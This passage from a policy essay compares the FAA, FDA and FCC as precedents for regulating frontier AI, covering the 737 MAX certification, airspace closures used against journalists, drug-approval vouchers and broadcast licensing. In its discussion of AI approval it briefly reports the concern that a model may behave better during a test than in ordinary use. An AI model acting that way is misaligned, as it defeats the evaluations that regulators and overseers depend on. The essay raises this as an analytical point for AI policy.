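A general rule is poorly suited to punishing one utility or rewarding another, because it applies to every company. Someone who wanted to do that would use the utility's individual licence, over which the White House has less formal control. But some NRC decisions about a single company's product are also rules. The NRC approves containers for spent nuclear fuel by adding each model to its regulations, and Camacho reports that the White House has reviewed those approvals too.

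## The Federal Aviation Administration: certification left to manufacturers, airspace closed to cameras

The FAA sets safety rules for American aviation and runs air traffic control. Khanna named airplanes alongside nuclear power when he described the agency he wants for AI. The FAA began in 1958 as an independent agency, but it has been part of the Department of Transportation (DOT) since 1967, and the president can remove its administrator before the five-year term ends. Its history is useful after *Slaughter* because it earned its reputation without the job protection that NRC commissioners used to have.

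### How an airliner gets approved

A manufacturer with a new airliner applies for a type certificate, which approves the design. The company and the FAA first agree on a list of requirements, called the certification basis. Most come from published standards, and the FAA writes special conditions for features the standards don't cover. The company then proposes how it will show that the design meets each requirement, by calculation, laboratory test, simulator session or flight. After the company does this work and writes it up, somebody with FAA authority checks the result and signs a finding of compliance. Once every item has a signature, the FAA issues the certificate. The factory needs its own approval, and so does each finished aircraft before it can carry passengers. After that the manufacturer must report defects, and the FAA can order repairs or ground the fleet. *Certified Safe* (2024)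 proposes a similar sequence for frontier models, except that the regulator would have to give permission before training starts.

The person who signs certification approvals for the FAA often works for the manufacturer. Congress has let officials delegate certification work to private individuals since 1950. In 2005 the FAA created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which it authorises a whole company to select and manage the employees who act on the FAA's behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 such employees.

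The FAA has good reasons to leave certification work to manufacturers. Boeing's engineers know a Boeing design better than any official could, and the FAA cannot afford to hire their equivalents. In March 2019 its acting administrator, Daniel Elwell, told senators that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. An equally clear weakness is that the people signing for the FAA depend on Boeing for their pay and promotion.

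### The 737 MAX

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. It asked the FAA to amend the type certificate it had held for the 737 since 1967 rather than issue a new one, so that many unchanged parts could stay under older standards. Boeing also wanted airlines to move their 737 pilots to the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if the FAA required it.

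The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which made the nose rise too easily in some steep manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilts the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The first version activated only when both the angle to the oncoming air and the g-force were high, and it could move the tail by only 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing extended MCAS to slower flight, dropped the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees per activation. MCAS now depended on one vane that measures the angle of the oncoming air. Every MAX has two such vanes, as the House Transportation Committee (2020) noted, and relying on one went against an FAA requirement.

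Suppose a vane gives a false reading once in 100,000 flight hours. If MCAS acted only when two independent vanes agreed, both would be wrong in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours. FAA rules require a failure that would probably destroy the aircraft to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Boeing put an MCAS failure in a milder category because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew this and did not report it.

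Boeing also did not send the FAA a revised safety analysis after the 2016 change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the more powerful version of MCAS, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training requirements did not. Those officials agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty vane set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA told airlines to remind their pilots of an existing procedure for uncommanded tail movements. Its analysts estimated that the MAX might have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet without a fix, but the agency let the plane fly while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 another false reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight,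 and 157 people died. China and the European Union grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March, and it stayed out of service for 20 months.

### Capture or ignorance

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House committee's Democratic majority, blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and secrecy, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". It also described FAA managers overruling their own specialists in Boeing's favour. In one case the specialists wanted better protection for the MAX's rudder cables in case an engine broke apart, and in another they objected to the lightning protection of the 787's fuel tanks.

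The DOT Office of Inspector General gave more weight to the FAA's ignorance. Its February 2021 report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. But the FAA's guidance did not deal adequately with new technology in an old model, and officials did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the Lion Air crash. World of Aviation reports that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had 47 employees, about one for every 32 Boeing delegates.

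There is little evidence of capture in the approval of MCAS, because Boeing had not properly described the system to the officials who approved it. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and it agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it in compensation to airlines, to settle a criminal conspiracy charge. The NRC was also misinformed about Davis-Besse, but it had at least drafted an order to shut that plant, while the FAA's engineers did not know there was anything to stop. An agency that learns about a product mainly from its maker, as AI evaluators often do, can make this kind of mistake even if it has no wish to favor the company.

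The dispute over the rudder cables and the events after the crashes are better evidence of capture than the original certification, because ignorance does not explain them. Over the cables, the FAA's specialists understood the danger, and their managers sided with Boeing. After the crashes, everyone at the agency knew what MCAS could do. Yet Senate Commerce Committee staff found that Boeing "inappropriately influenced" the simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure, which the FAA was running to decide whether the MAX could return. The staff also found that senior FAA leaders may have obstructed the inspector general's review.

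The industry was also partly responsible for the shortage of expertise. Manufacturers had lobbied Congress for years to widen delegation, and a law signed 24 days before the Lion Air crash pushed the FAA to use it more fully. A regulator with too few engineers may defer to a company honestly, but its staffing level is still the result of someone's decision.

### Delegation cut back, then partly restored

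Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS, and the FAA must review new and critical design features itself before it delegates any findings about them. The FAA also approves the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, provides advisers they can consult, and can fine managers who pressure them. The Act kept delegation, and in 2021 the inspector general still doubted that the FAA could spot future high-risk problems at Boeing's unit.

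The FAA had already taken back the final approval of each finished MAX in November 2019, and it did the same for the 787 in 2022. That year Boeing asked to renew its ODA for five years, and the FAA granted three. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX over Oregon because workers had left out the bolts that held it. Mike Whitaker, then the FAA's administrator, told senators that the agency had been "too hands off". The agency put more inspectors in the factories and capped MAX production at 38 a month. In February 2024 a group of experts set up under the 2020 Act reported that Boeing's delegates could still face retaliation from their managers.

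Since 2025 the FAA has relaxed some of its controls on Boeing, though its rules on delegating design work, where the MCAS failure occurred, remain stricter than they were in 2016. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's ODA for three years. That September it let Boeing approve some finished MAXs and 787s again, with the company and the FAA taking alternate weeks, and in October it raised the MAX production cap to 42 a month.

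### The safety record

Despite all this, flying on an American airline is very safe, and many people consider this the best argument for agencies like the FAA. *Certified Safe* counts two deaths in US commercial aviation from 2010 to mid-2024, with more than ten million flights a year. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Even counting those deaths, about one person died for every two million passenger airline flights over the 15 years.

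It is hard to know how much of the credit belongs to certification. Pilots report their own mistakes under schemes that protect them from punishment, and a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates every airline accident. After a crash near Buffalo in 2009, Congress also required co-pilots to have more experience. Airlines have strong commercial reasons to avoid crashes too. The figure also covers only American airlines, although the FAA's certificates affect passengers everywhere. It therefore leaves out all 346 people who died on the MAX, since both planes belonged to foreign airlines.

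The Washington collision exposed a weakness in how the FAA managed helicopter routes. The agency had drawn one very close to a runway approach. Investigators found that helicopters and airliners had come near each other there more than 15,000 times in just over three years, and the FAA had the data but had not moved the route.

Still, the record makes it hard to believe that the FAA is strongly captured. Its leniency towards Boeing led to hundreds of deaths, but American passengers are far safer than they were in the decades before delegation took its present form. In certifying aircraft, then, the FAA looks like a typical safety regulator. It is useful but too close to the industry, and nobody in the MAX affair used a certificate to punish a critic.

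### Ferguson, 2014

The FAA can also close airspace by publishing a notice to pilots, usually because of a wildfire, a rocket launch or a presidential visit. The notice needs no public comment and can take effect within hours.

On 9 August 2014 a police officer in Ferguson, Missouri, shot and killed Michael Brown, an unarmed 18-year-old, and large protests followed. St. Louis County police asked the FAA to close the airspace, saying someone had fired at their helicopter. The FAA agreed and restricted flights over about 37 square miles until 22 August.

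The Associated Press's *Ferguson No-Fly Zone Intended To Keep Media Away From Protests* (2014) drew on recordings of FAA telephone calls obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. On 12 August, FAA managers were trying to reword the closure of airspace over Ferguson so that airliners could reach the nearby St. Louis airport. One said of the police, "They finally admitted it really was to keep the media out." Another said the police did not mind commercial traffic flying through all day. A manager called the reported gunfire at a police helicopter unconfirmed "rumors", and the police later could not produce an incident report or show any damage to the helicopter.

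The FAA had no category of closure that excluded only journalists. Its managers chose a less restrictive one, which legally admitted accredited reporters if they filed a flight plan. One official said this type of closure often keeps the press out anyway because "they don't understand the difference." The published notice made misunderstanding likely, since it allowed in only aircraft working under police direction and planes using the airport. Brian Thouvenot, news director of the St. Louis station KMOV, told the Los Angeles Times that nobody had informed his station of the exception (*Officials deny Ferguson no-fly zone was designed to keep out media*, 2014). KMOV filmed from above 3,000 feet instead.

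The police said they had acted for safety, and Michael Huerta, the FAA's administrator, said the agency had never banned the media and that no outlet had objected at the time. The recordings start after the police made their first request, so they do not rule out that the police really feared gunfire. But the recordings do show that officials kept the closure in force after learning that its main purpose was to exclude reporters, and that they chose wording they expected to keep reporters out.

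With the FAA's help, the police repurposed a power meant to protect aircraft and used it against observers. There is no sign that the White House was involved, and President Obama publicly criticised the arrests of reporters in Ferguson while the closure was in force. Nobody stopped the closure, and the recordings became public more than two months after it ended.

Two years later, during protests against an oil pipeline at Standing Rock in North Dakota, a journalist used a drone to film police spraying demonstrators with fire hoses in freezing weather. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) says the authorities also obtained an FAA flight restriction there. No comparable recordings have come out, so the purpose of that restriction is less certain.

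### Drones near immigration agents, 2026

In January 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had more than 3,000 immigration agents in Minneapolis. On 7 January agents shot and killed Renee Good, a US citizen, and bystanders' videos led to larger protests. Nine days later the FAA banned drones across the country from flying within 3,000 feet of DHS facilities and vehicles, or less than 1,000 feet above them. It had earlier advised pilots to keep away from military and Energy Department convoys, but had never applied such a restriction to DHS vehicles on land.

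The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press attached the full notice to its *Petition for Review of an Order of the Federal Aviation Administration* (2026). The notice was due to run until 29 October 2027. Pilots who broke the ban risked criminal charges, fines and the loss of their licences, and agents could seize or destroy a drone they considered a credible threat. The ban moved with the vehicles, many of them unmarked. A 3,000-foot radius covers about one square mile, so a few dozen cars spread around Minneapolis would have closed most of the sky over the city. Pilots could not have known where flying was still allowed.

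Savino (2026), in *FAA Replaces Controversial Roving Drone TFR NOTAM After Legal Challenge*, reports that two days after issuing the ban, the FAA told its staff to send every known violation of a flight restriction to its lawyers, with no option of a warning. Yet officials admitted in internal messages that the notice was "ambiguous" and that any flight risked breaking it by accident.

The FAA published no reason for the ban at the time. Months later an official, Travis Fiebelkorn, told the court it was meant to protect "the flying public" by warning drone operators to keep away from covered vehicles. The ACLU and several press groups reply in *Brief of American Civil Liberties Union Foundation* (2026) that nobody can keep away from a car they cannot identify. They believe the real aim was to stop journalists filming immigration agents. They point to the timing and to a similar drone ban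 the FAA had imposed over Chicago in October 2025, at DHS's request, during another immigration operation. Kristi Noem, who then ran DHS, had called filming agents "violence".

A more innocent explanation is that the ban protects federal convoys from drones. Savino, who criticises the ban, accepts that convoys need this protection, for example when US Marshals move cartel leaders, and the Justice Department had been asking Congress to deal with the problem since 2022. That need could justify some restriction around some convoys, but it does not easily justify a nationwide ban around every DHS car, and it is not the reason the FAA gave. The 2026 ban is probably a case of repurposing, but the evidence is circumstantial. No recording or email like those from Ferguson has emerged, though a court could still order the release of more evidence.

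On 16 March, Robert Levine, a Minneapolis photojournalist who had stopped flying his drones, asked a federal appeals court in Washington to strike down the ban. He asked for immediate relief on 10 April, and five days later the FAA withdrew the ban. The FAA's *National Security Advisory for Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Operations* (2026) replaced it and advises pilots to avoid flying near vehicles of four departments, now including Justice. The advisory drops the fixed distances and the threat of prosecution. It has no end date, and agents can still destroy a drone they consider a credible threat.

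Levine is continuing the case because the FAA could bring the ban back, and could still penalise flights made while it was in force. Cope (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Must Vacate a Drone Flight Restriction*, was still urging the judges in late September to strike down the ban. A ruling would matter for later closures, and there has already been one. On 16 October the government barred unauthorised drones from flying up to 400 feet above a strip one nautical mile wide along the Mexican border. Newsroom America's *DHS, DOT and Department of War Impose Drone Flight Restriction* (2026) reports that officials cited drug cartels' drones and the safety of federal staff. This closure could also hinder filming of border agents, but pilots can find the strip on a map, and the stated reasons fit the location.

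### Why one agency failed in two directions

The FAA was in a weaker position with Boeing than with news crews. It needs the manufacturer's data, engineers and cooperation to certify an airliner, and the company has years to make its case. But it can close airspace without any help from the people it shuts out. Police requested the closure in Ferguson and DHS requested the one in Chicago, and pilots learned of each from the published notice. Pilots who wanted to object had to sue after the closure had begun. The FAA's behavior therefore depends less on its being a safety regulator than on which of its powers someone wants to use.

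The two procedures also move at very different speeds. In 2016 Congress gave the FAA 180 days to create a process for owners of sites such as power plants to request drone restrictions. The agency took about ten years to propose one, an example of the ossification McGarity described. Stanley (2026) responded to the proposal in *Flight Restrictions Threaten to Smother Drone Journalism*, accepting limits over a nuclear plant but warning of the effect on journalism. The nationwide ban of January 2026 went through no such process. According to the ACLU, its entire official record is four pages long and consists of the notice and one two-day email thread.

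## The Food and Drug Administration: delay, dependence on industry and the leverage of approval

The FAA can close airspace within hours. The FDA's main power, deciding which medicines companies can sell in the United States, works much more slowly, and a company may spend years and hundreds of millions of dollars on a drug before it gets an answer. That power is so well known that critics now accuse Washington of running an "FDA for AI". The FDA is part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and has never been independent. The president could already dismiss its commissioner at will, so *Slaughter* changed little for it.

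### Trials first, then permission

Under a 1906 law, the federal government could act against a bad medicine only after it was on sale. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and Congress responded by requiring companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe. If the agency did not object within a set period, usually 60 days, the company could start selling the drug.

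The current system dates from 1962. Thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking its distributor for more data. Congress ended automatic approval and required "substantial evidence", from well-controlled studies, that a drug works.

A company tests a new molecule on animals and then asks the FDA to let it begin trials in people. In phase I, a few dozen volunteers, usually healthy, take the drug so that researchers can look for toxic effects. In phase II, up to a few hundred patients take it, which helps the company choose a dose and gives early signs of benefit. In phase III, hundreds or thousands of patients receive either the drug or a comparison treatment, and researchers measure how well the drug works and how often it does harm. The company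 then submits all the results and details of its manufacturing, and FDA scientists decide whether to approve the drug. After approval, the agency can demand further trials, change the label or take the drug off the market.

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) treat compulsory testing combined with a veto as the essence of approval regulation. Companies test more thoroughly than they otherwise would, because the FDA asks for stronger evidence than they would need to satisfy themselves. They also have reason to stay on good terms with the agency. Drug companies earn most from their newest products, so even a profitable company depends on future approvals.

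### Peltzman and the missing drugs

The best-known estimate of the 1962 law's cost is in the economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the law and about 16 a year in the rest of the 1960s. Peltzman used the size of the drug market to predict how many would have appeared without the law, and blamed the law for the whole shortfall. He also concluded that it had kept few useless drugs off the market. He estimated that consumers lost $250 million to $500 million a year, equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on the $5 billion they spent annually on medicines.

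Critics replied that new drugs had already become scarcer before 1962, and that thalidomide would have made companies and doctors more careful whatever the law. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas tried to separate the law's effect from other causes by comparing the United States with Britain, which did not yet require proof of efficacy. The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. That suggests that American regulation roughly halved the productivity of research and that something else caused the rest of the fall.

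Peltzman also seems to have underestimated the benefits of the 1962 law. It made the FDA re-examine the drugs it had allowed onto the market since 1938, with help from panels of the National Academy of Sciences. By 1984 the agency had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective.

The 1962 law gave the FDA 180 days to decide on an application, but by the late 1980s the average new drug waited more than two years. This is a clearer case of ossification than anything in the NRC's handling of Vogtle.

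### Fees, deadlines and aducanumab

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their drugs, and the agency promised to meet deadlines in return. The fee for a full application is now more than $4 million. Fees provide over half of the drug-review budget, the former FDA official Grail Sipes writes in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Hazards Ahead for FDA’s Drug Review Process* (2026). The FDA aims to decide within ten months of accepting an application, or six if the drug may improve on existing treatments for a serious disease. Review times fell by about half in the 1990s.

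A company pays its fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so the agency does not lose money by rejecting a drug. But Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates the next set of deadlines with the industry. If the fees lapsed, the FDA would have to lay off many of its reviewers.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for the drugs approved just before a deadline. At that ratio, if companies withdrew 2 in every 100 of the other drugs, they would withdraw about 10 in every 100 of these. The estimate is rough because withdrawals are rare, and the data were compatible with any ratio from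 1.3 to about 28.

FDA staff disputed the data, but Carpenter and three other co-authors found the same pattern in a larger study in 2012. The pattern more likely arose because reviewers with a deadline to meet sometimes stopped asking questions too early than because difficult drugs take longest to review. Drugs approved after a missed deadline had taken even longer, and they were in the comparison group.

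The approval of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug made by Biogen, raised suspicions of capture. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials because an early analysis predicted failure. With more data, one trial showed a small benefit at the highest dose and the other showed none. FDA staff then worked with Biogen to prepare an application, and together they wrote the briefing document for the agency's outside advisers. On 6 November 2020 the advisers voted on whether the better trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

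The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 anyway, because it cleared a protein called amyloid from the brain, which might eventually help patients. Officials had told the advisers the agency was not relying on amyloid. Three advisers resigned, and Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year. Staff of two House committees later counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen over 12 months, and found that the agency had not kept proper records of many of them.

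There is evidence that the company influenced the agency, and the agency's own advisers and a staff statistician opposed the decision. This is a case of capture, though less clear-cut than Davis-Besse, because Alzheimer's patients and their families had also pressed hard for approval. Medicare limited the damage by refusing to pay for the drug outside clinical trials, and Biogen abandoned it in 2024.

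### An agency that guards its name

Carpenter, who wrote about capture with Moss, argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that FDA officials mainly protect the agency's reputation among scientists, doctors, patients, companies and Congress. He thinks that neither capture nor slowness describes the agency well. The harm from approving a dangerous drug is public and hard to undo, while people who suffer because a good drug is held back may never know that it existed. Officials therefore tend to be careful, unless patients organise and make the delay visible. In October 1988 more than a thousand AIDS activists besieged the FDA's headquarters, and the agency soon found ways to approve AIDS drugs faster.

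Carpenter had set out part of the argument mathematically in *Protection without Capture* (2004). In his model, a regulator reviews trial results as they arrive and decides when to approve a drug. The longer it waits, the more it learns about the drug's dangers, but the more pressure it faces from patients. It approves the drug once that pressure outweighs the value of learning more. Patients press harder for the first treatment for a disease than for the fifth, so the companies that arrive first get faster reviews. An outsider might think the regulator was protecting established firms, as Stigler would expect, even though no firm had influenced it.

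The theory explains why the same agency could be too slow in the 1970s and too quick with aducanumab. It is less useful for predicting a single decision, because almost any outcome will please one of the FDA's audiences. It is easier to test on the timing of many approvals, which researchers can measure.

Reputation should also discourage political misuse, since the FDA would lose doctors' trust if it made a drug decision to please a president. But that works only if the people who care about the agency's reputation can refuse the president's request.

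### Mifepristone and tobacco

France approved mifepristone, a drug that ends early pregnancies, in 1988. The FDA often let patients import small amounts of unapproved medicines for their own use, but in 1989, after complaints from anti-abortion members of Congress, it excluded mifepristone. In 1992 customs officers seized pills that Leona Benten, who was pregnant, had brought from Europe to challenge the ban. Judge Charles Sifton found that officials had acted for political reasons and not out of real concern for safety. An appeals court suspended the ruling before a full trial, and the Supreme Court declined to give Benten back her pills.

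The import ban counts as repurposing, judging by the evidence Sifton had. Officials used a rule about unsafe medicines to stop women from having abortions, and the ban lasted until President Clinton ordered a review in 1993. Another judge reached a similar conclusion about emergency contraception in 2009, finding that FDA leaders had delayed sales without a prescription because of political pressure.

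The FDA approved mifepristone in 2000, and opponents of abortion have called that decision political ever since. *FDA says its safety review of abortion pill will continue* (Perrone, 2026) reports that the agency has repeatedly reaffirmed that the drug is safe and has dropped the requirement to dispense it in person. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. nevertheless ordered a new review after anti-abortion groups lobbied for one. The FDA expects to finish a safety study in mid-December 2026 and report by March 2027, and will then decide whether to restrict the drug. Anti-abortion campaigners have criticized the timetable as too slow.

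So far, the FDA's new review of mifepristone is a case of political direction. It would become repurposing if the agency restricted the drug on evidence it would consider too weak to restrict any other drug.

The tobacco dispute was about the limits of the agency's power. In 1996, after saying for decades that it had no authority over cigarettes, the FDA declared that nicotine was a drug and that cigarettes were devices for delivering it. It then restricted sales and advertising to teenagers, with President Clinton's support. In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down the rules 5–4. The majority reasoned that if the FDA had authority over tobacco, it would have to ban it as unsafe, but Congress had passed several laws that assumed cigarettes would stay on sale.

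This was an attempt at function creep, although Koops might not call it that, since the FDA made the change openly and all at once. It was not repurposing, because the FDA was targeting cigarette companies for health reasons. Congress gave the FDA power over tobacco in 2009, so judges and lawmakers had mainly disagreed about who should decide.

### Price cuts for faster reviews

In June 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, announced "national priority vouchers", which promised a decision on a drug in one or two months. Sipes reports Makary's estimate that a voucher could be worth more than $100 million to a company. When the FDA chose the first nine drugs that October, HHS's *FDA Awards First-Ever National Priority Vouchers to Nine Sponsors* (2025) listed two unusual grounds among the possible reasons for selection: domestic manufacturing and "Most Favored Nation pricing", which means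 charging Americans no more than patients pay in other rich countries.

In at least some cases, the government openly exchanged faster drug reviews for promises about prices and factories. The clearest case is Pergoveris, a fertility drug made by EMD Serono. *President Donald J. Trump Announces Actions to Lower Costs and Expand Access* (White House, 2025) presented the drug's voucher for faster review alongside the company's promises to cut prices and start manufacturing in the United States. EMD Serono's account of the agreement (2025) also listed the voucher application, next to an exemption from tariffs.

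Three weeks later, Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk agreed to cut the prices of their obesity drugs. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Announces Major Developments in Bringing Most-Favored-Nation Pricing* (2025), the price of Wegovy would fall from $1,350 a month to $350 for patients who bought it through a government website. The fact sheet also listed at least $27 billion of new investment in American factories by Lilly and $10 billion by Novo, but did not mention the voucher each company received that day. *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns* (Perrone, 2026) reports, citing people involved, that FDA staff scrambled to vet the vouchers in time for Trump's news conference. In December, two Merck drugs received vouchers for affordability the day Merck and eight other companies announced pricing deals.

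None of this shows how much a voucher was worth in the bargaining, because the companies also got relief from tariffs. Some vouchers also involved no deal. The consumer group CSPI (2026) found that 10 of the 22 vouchers had gone to companies with White House pricing agreements. That share is limited evidence that vouchers were traded for agreements, because the agreements covered many of the largest drugmakers. Bilodeau (2026), in *A hidden tradeoff in Trump’s drug pricing deals*, counted 26 companies with agreements by September. CSPI could find no published reason for 13 of the vouchers.

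A voucher guaranteed a fast review but not approval. Officially the standards of evidence stayed the same, but Perrone's sources described a looser process. FDA staff normally take 60 days to check that an application is complete before they start reviewing it. Lilly wanted this done in one week for its obesity pill, and the company and the FDA settled on two. When reviewers pointed to apparent gaps in the data on the pill's chemistry, a senior official told them they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound. The FDA did delay two other drugs in the programme, partly over safety concerns.

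Political appointees also gained influence over the reviews. Career scientists at the FDA had nearly always decided whether to approve a drug, but this was a custom the commissioner could change. Perrone reports that a committee of senior officials voted on drugs with vouchers and that staff reviewers had no vote. FDA leaders maintained in February 2026 that the drug centres still made the final decision, according to the Office of Rep. Auchincloss (2026), a Massachusetts Democrat who opposed the voucher programme. By then, two senior officials, including the head of the FDA's drug centre, had declined to sign approvals under the programme because they doubted it was legal.

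Dan Troy, the FDA's chief lawyer under George W. Bush, thinks the law lets a commissioner reorganise reviews in this way. But no statute mentions these vouchers, and the FDA has acknowledged that it has no power over drug prices. The programme also grew in the way Koops describes. Makary first planned to issue at most five vouchers, for drugs nominated by career staff, but within months senior officials were contacting companies that had not applied. In April 2026 Trump ordered vouchers for suitable psychedelic drugs, and the FDA announced three within a week.

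On these facts, the vouchers are function creep under political direction. They are not repurposing, because the government wanted cheaper medicines and more factories, and nobody has shown that it used a voucher to silence a critic or punish a rival. Many patients will welcome the lower prices. But the vouchers show that a White House can use the timing of a safety review to get something unrelated to safety, as McChesney's theory predicts. Companies with a voucher had no reason to sue. A competitor could sue the FDA for treating it unfairly, but the same agency would decide on its next drug.

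Makary left in May 2026, and the FDA has awarded no vouchers since. McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, relays a Reuters report that the agency has shelved the programme, but HHS denies this. The FDA has approved 12 of the 22 drugs, and career scientists again control the timetable for the nine still under review.

### Approval regulation and frontier AI

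Carpenter and Ezell doubt that this system, as it stands, would work for frontier AI. A drug is the same molecule in the trial and in the pharmacy, but a company or its customers can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools, and each change may make it more dangerous. A regulator would have to decide which changes create a new product that needs its own approval. Test results for one version might also be of little use in judging the next.

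It would also have trouble knowing what to test for. Drug reviewers know that medicines often damage the liver, and a trial with thousands of patients shows roughly how often a drug does so. Nobody can list all the ways a frontier model might cause a catastrophe, let alone count enough cases to estimate a rate. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI safety tests to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before 2008, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. They add that a model may behave better during a test than in ordinary use.

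Approval before sale may come too late as well. A failed drug rarely hurts anyone if it is never sold, but any unreleased model could be stolen, a risk that led Anderljung and colleagues to consider licensing development. Carpenter and Ezell add that a regulator might even have to approve the operation of the data centre. Drug trials are hard to hide because they involve hospitals and patients. A company can train a model privately, though Carpenter and Ezell think the enormous amount of compute would often reveal the training.

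Carpenter and Ezell still consider approval regulation possible for AI in the future. The FDA began without a veto over new drugs, and its methods developed over decades along with pharmacology and statistics. Governments could similarly start by requiring AI companies to register models and report test results and accidents, then use what they learn to design better tests. Carpenter and Ezell admit a serious weakness in this gradual approach, which is that the worst harm might happen before regulators have learned enough.

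The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) takes a more favourable view and emphasises how much knowledge the FDA has produced. Companies studied how their drugs worked because they could not sell them otherwise, and the paper suggests that AI companies might learn more about their opaque systems under similar pressure. It also supports requiring developers to prove that a product is useful, as the 1962 law did for medicines, because nobody can weigh risks against unmeasured benefits.

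They agree with Carpenter and Ezell that approval is a poor fit for frontier models, and would apply it to particular uses of AI, where a regulator can say what the product is supposed to do. For the underlying models, they suggest borrowing from financial regulation instead and requiring at least clear documentation that covers the training data. They also warn against funding an AI regulator with industry fees, since these give companies leverage over it.

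AI Now's strongest argument for approval is that companies have the most reason to cooperate just before they can sell a product. The institute published this argument in August 2024, and the vouchers that Makary announced ten months later relied on the same incentive.

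## The Federal Communications Commission: a technical licence used as pressure on speech

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses radio and television stations. It has the same kind of leverage over them that the FDA has over drugmakers, but a station's product is speech. Presidents of both parties have tried to use that leverage against their critics, so the FCC is the hardest case for the view that technical regulators are rarely repurposed.

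### Licences and the ban on censorship

Two transmitters on the same frequency in the same area interfere with each other. In 1912, after the *Titanic* sank, Congress required a licence to transmit but gave officials no power to refuse one. In 1926 a court ruled that officials also could not punish a station for changing its frequency. Hundreds of stations then broadcast on whatever frequencies they liked, and in many cities listeners heard mostly noise.

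The Radio Act of 1927 created a commission to assign frequencies, and the Communications Act of 1934 passed its powers to the FCC. Both laws allowed a station a licence only if this would serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". An engineer can work out how many stations a city has room for, but not which applicants deserve a licence. The commission used the public-interest test to choose among them, and the test let it consider what a station broadcast.

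Both laws also banned censorship. The 1934 Act denies the FCC any power to censor and forbids any "regulation or condition" that interferes with free speech by radio. But judges soon read the ban narrowly. In 1930 the commission refused to renew the licence of John Brinkley, who used his Kansas station to prescribe his own medicines to listeners he had never met. An appeals court held that the refusal was not censorship, because the commission had judged the programmes after Brinkley broadcast them. A station could therefore broadcast what it liked, but the commission could count those broadcasts against it at renewal. Licences at first came up for renewal at least every three years, and now normally do so every eight.

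### The fairness doctrine in the 1960s

From 1949 the FCC's fairness doctrine required stations to cover controversial public issues and to give time to opposing views. In 1963 the commission added that stations had to broadcast opposing views free if nobody would pay for the airtime.

Many small radio stations depended on income from preachers and commentators, mostly conservative, who paid for their airtime. Suppose a station sold one of them 15 minutes for $10 and then had to give away 15 minutes for a reply. It had earned $10 for half an hour and still had to answer the FCC's letter about the complaint, so it was cheaper to drop the programme.

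The Cato Institute's *How JFK Censored Right-Wing Radio* (2020) describes a Kennedy administration campaign against right-wing broadcasters that combined tax audits with fairness complaints. The Cato Institute's *John F. Kennedy Did What Donald Trump Only Wishes He Could Do* adds that Kennedy was recorded in the Oval Office discussing how to combat these broadcasters, and that the leaders of the car workers' union had drawn up the original plan at the administration's request. The Democratic National Committee sent supporters a kit on how to demand airtime. According to a column in Townhall (2012), Bill Ruder, a former assistant secretary of commerce, recalled that the strategy was to "challenge and harass right-wing broadcasters" until they found it too expensive to continue.

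Cato, a libertarian think tank, says the campaign drove conservative broadcasters off hundreds of stations within a few years. That decline is hard to attribute to the FCC's rules alone, because several of the broadcasters lost their tax exemptions, and much of their income, at the same time.

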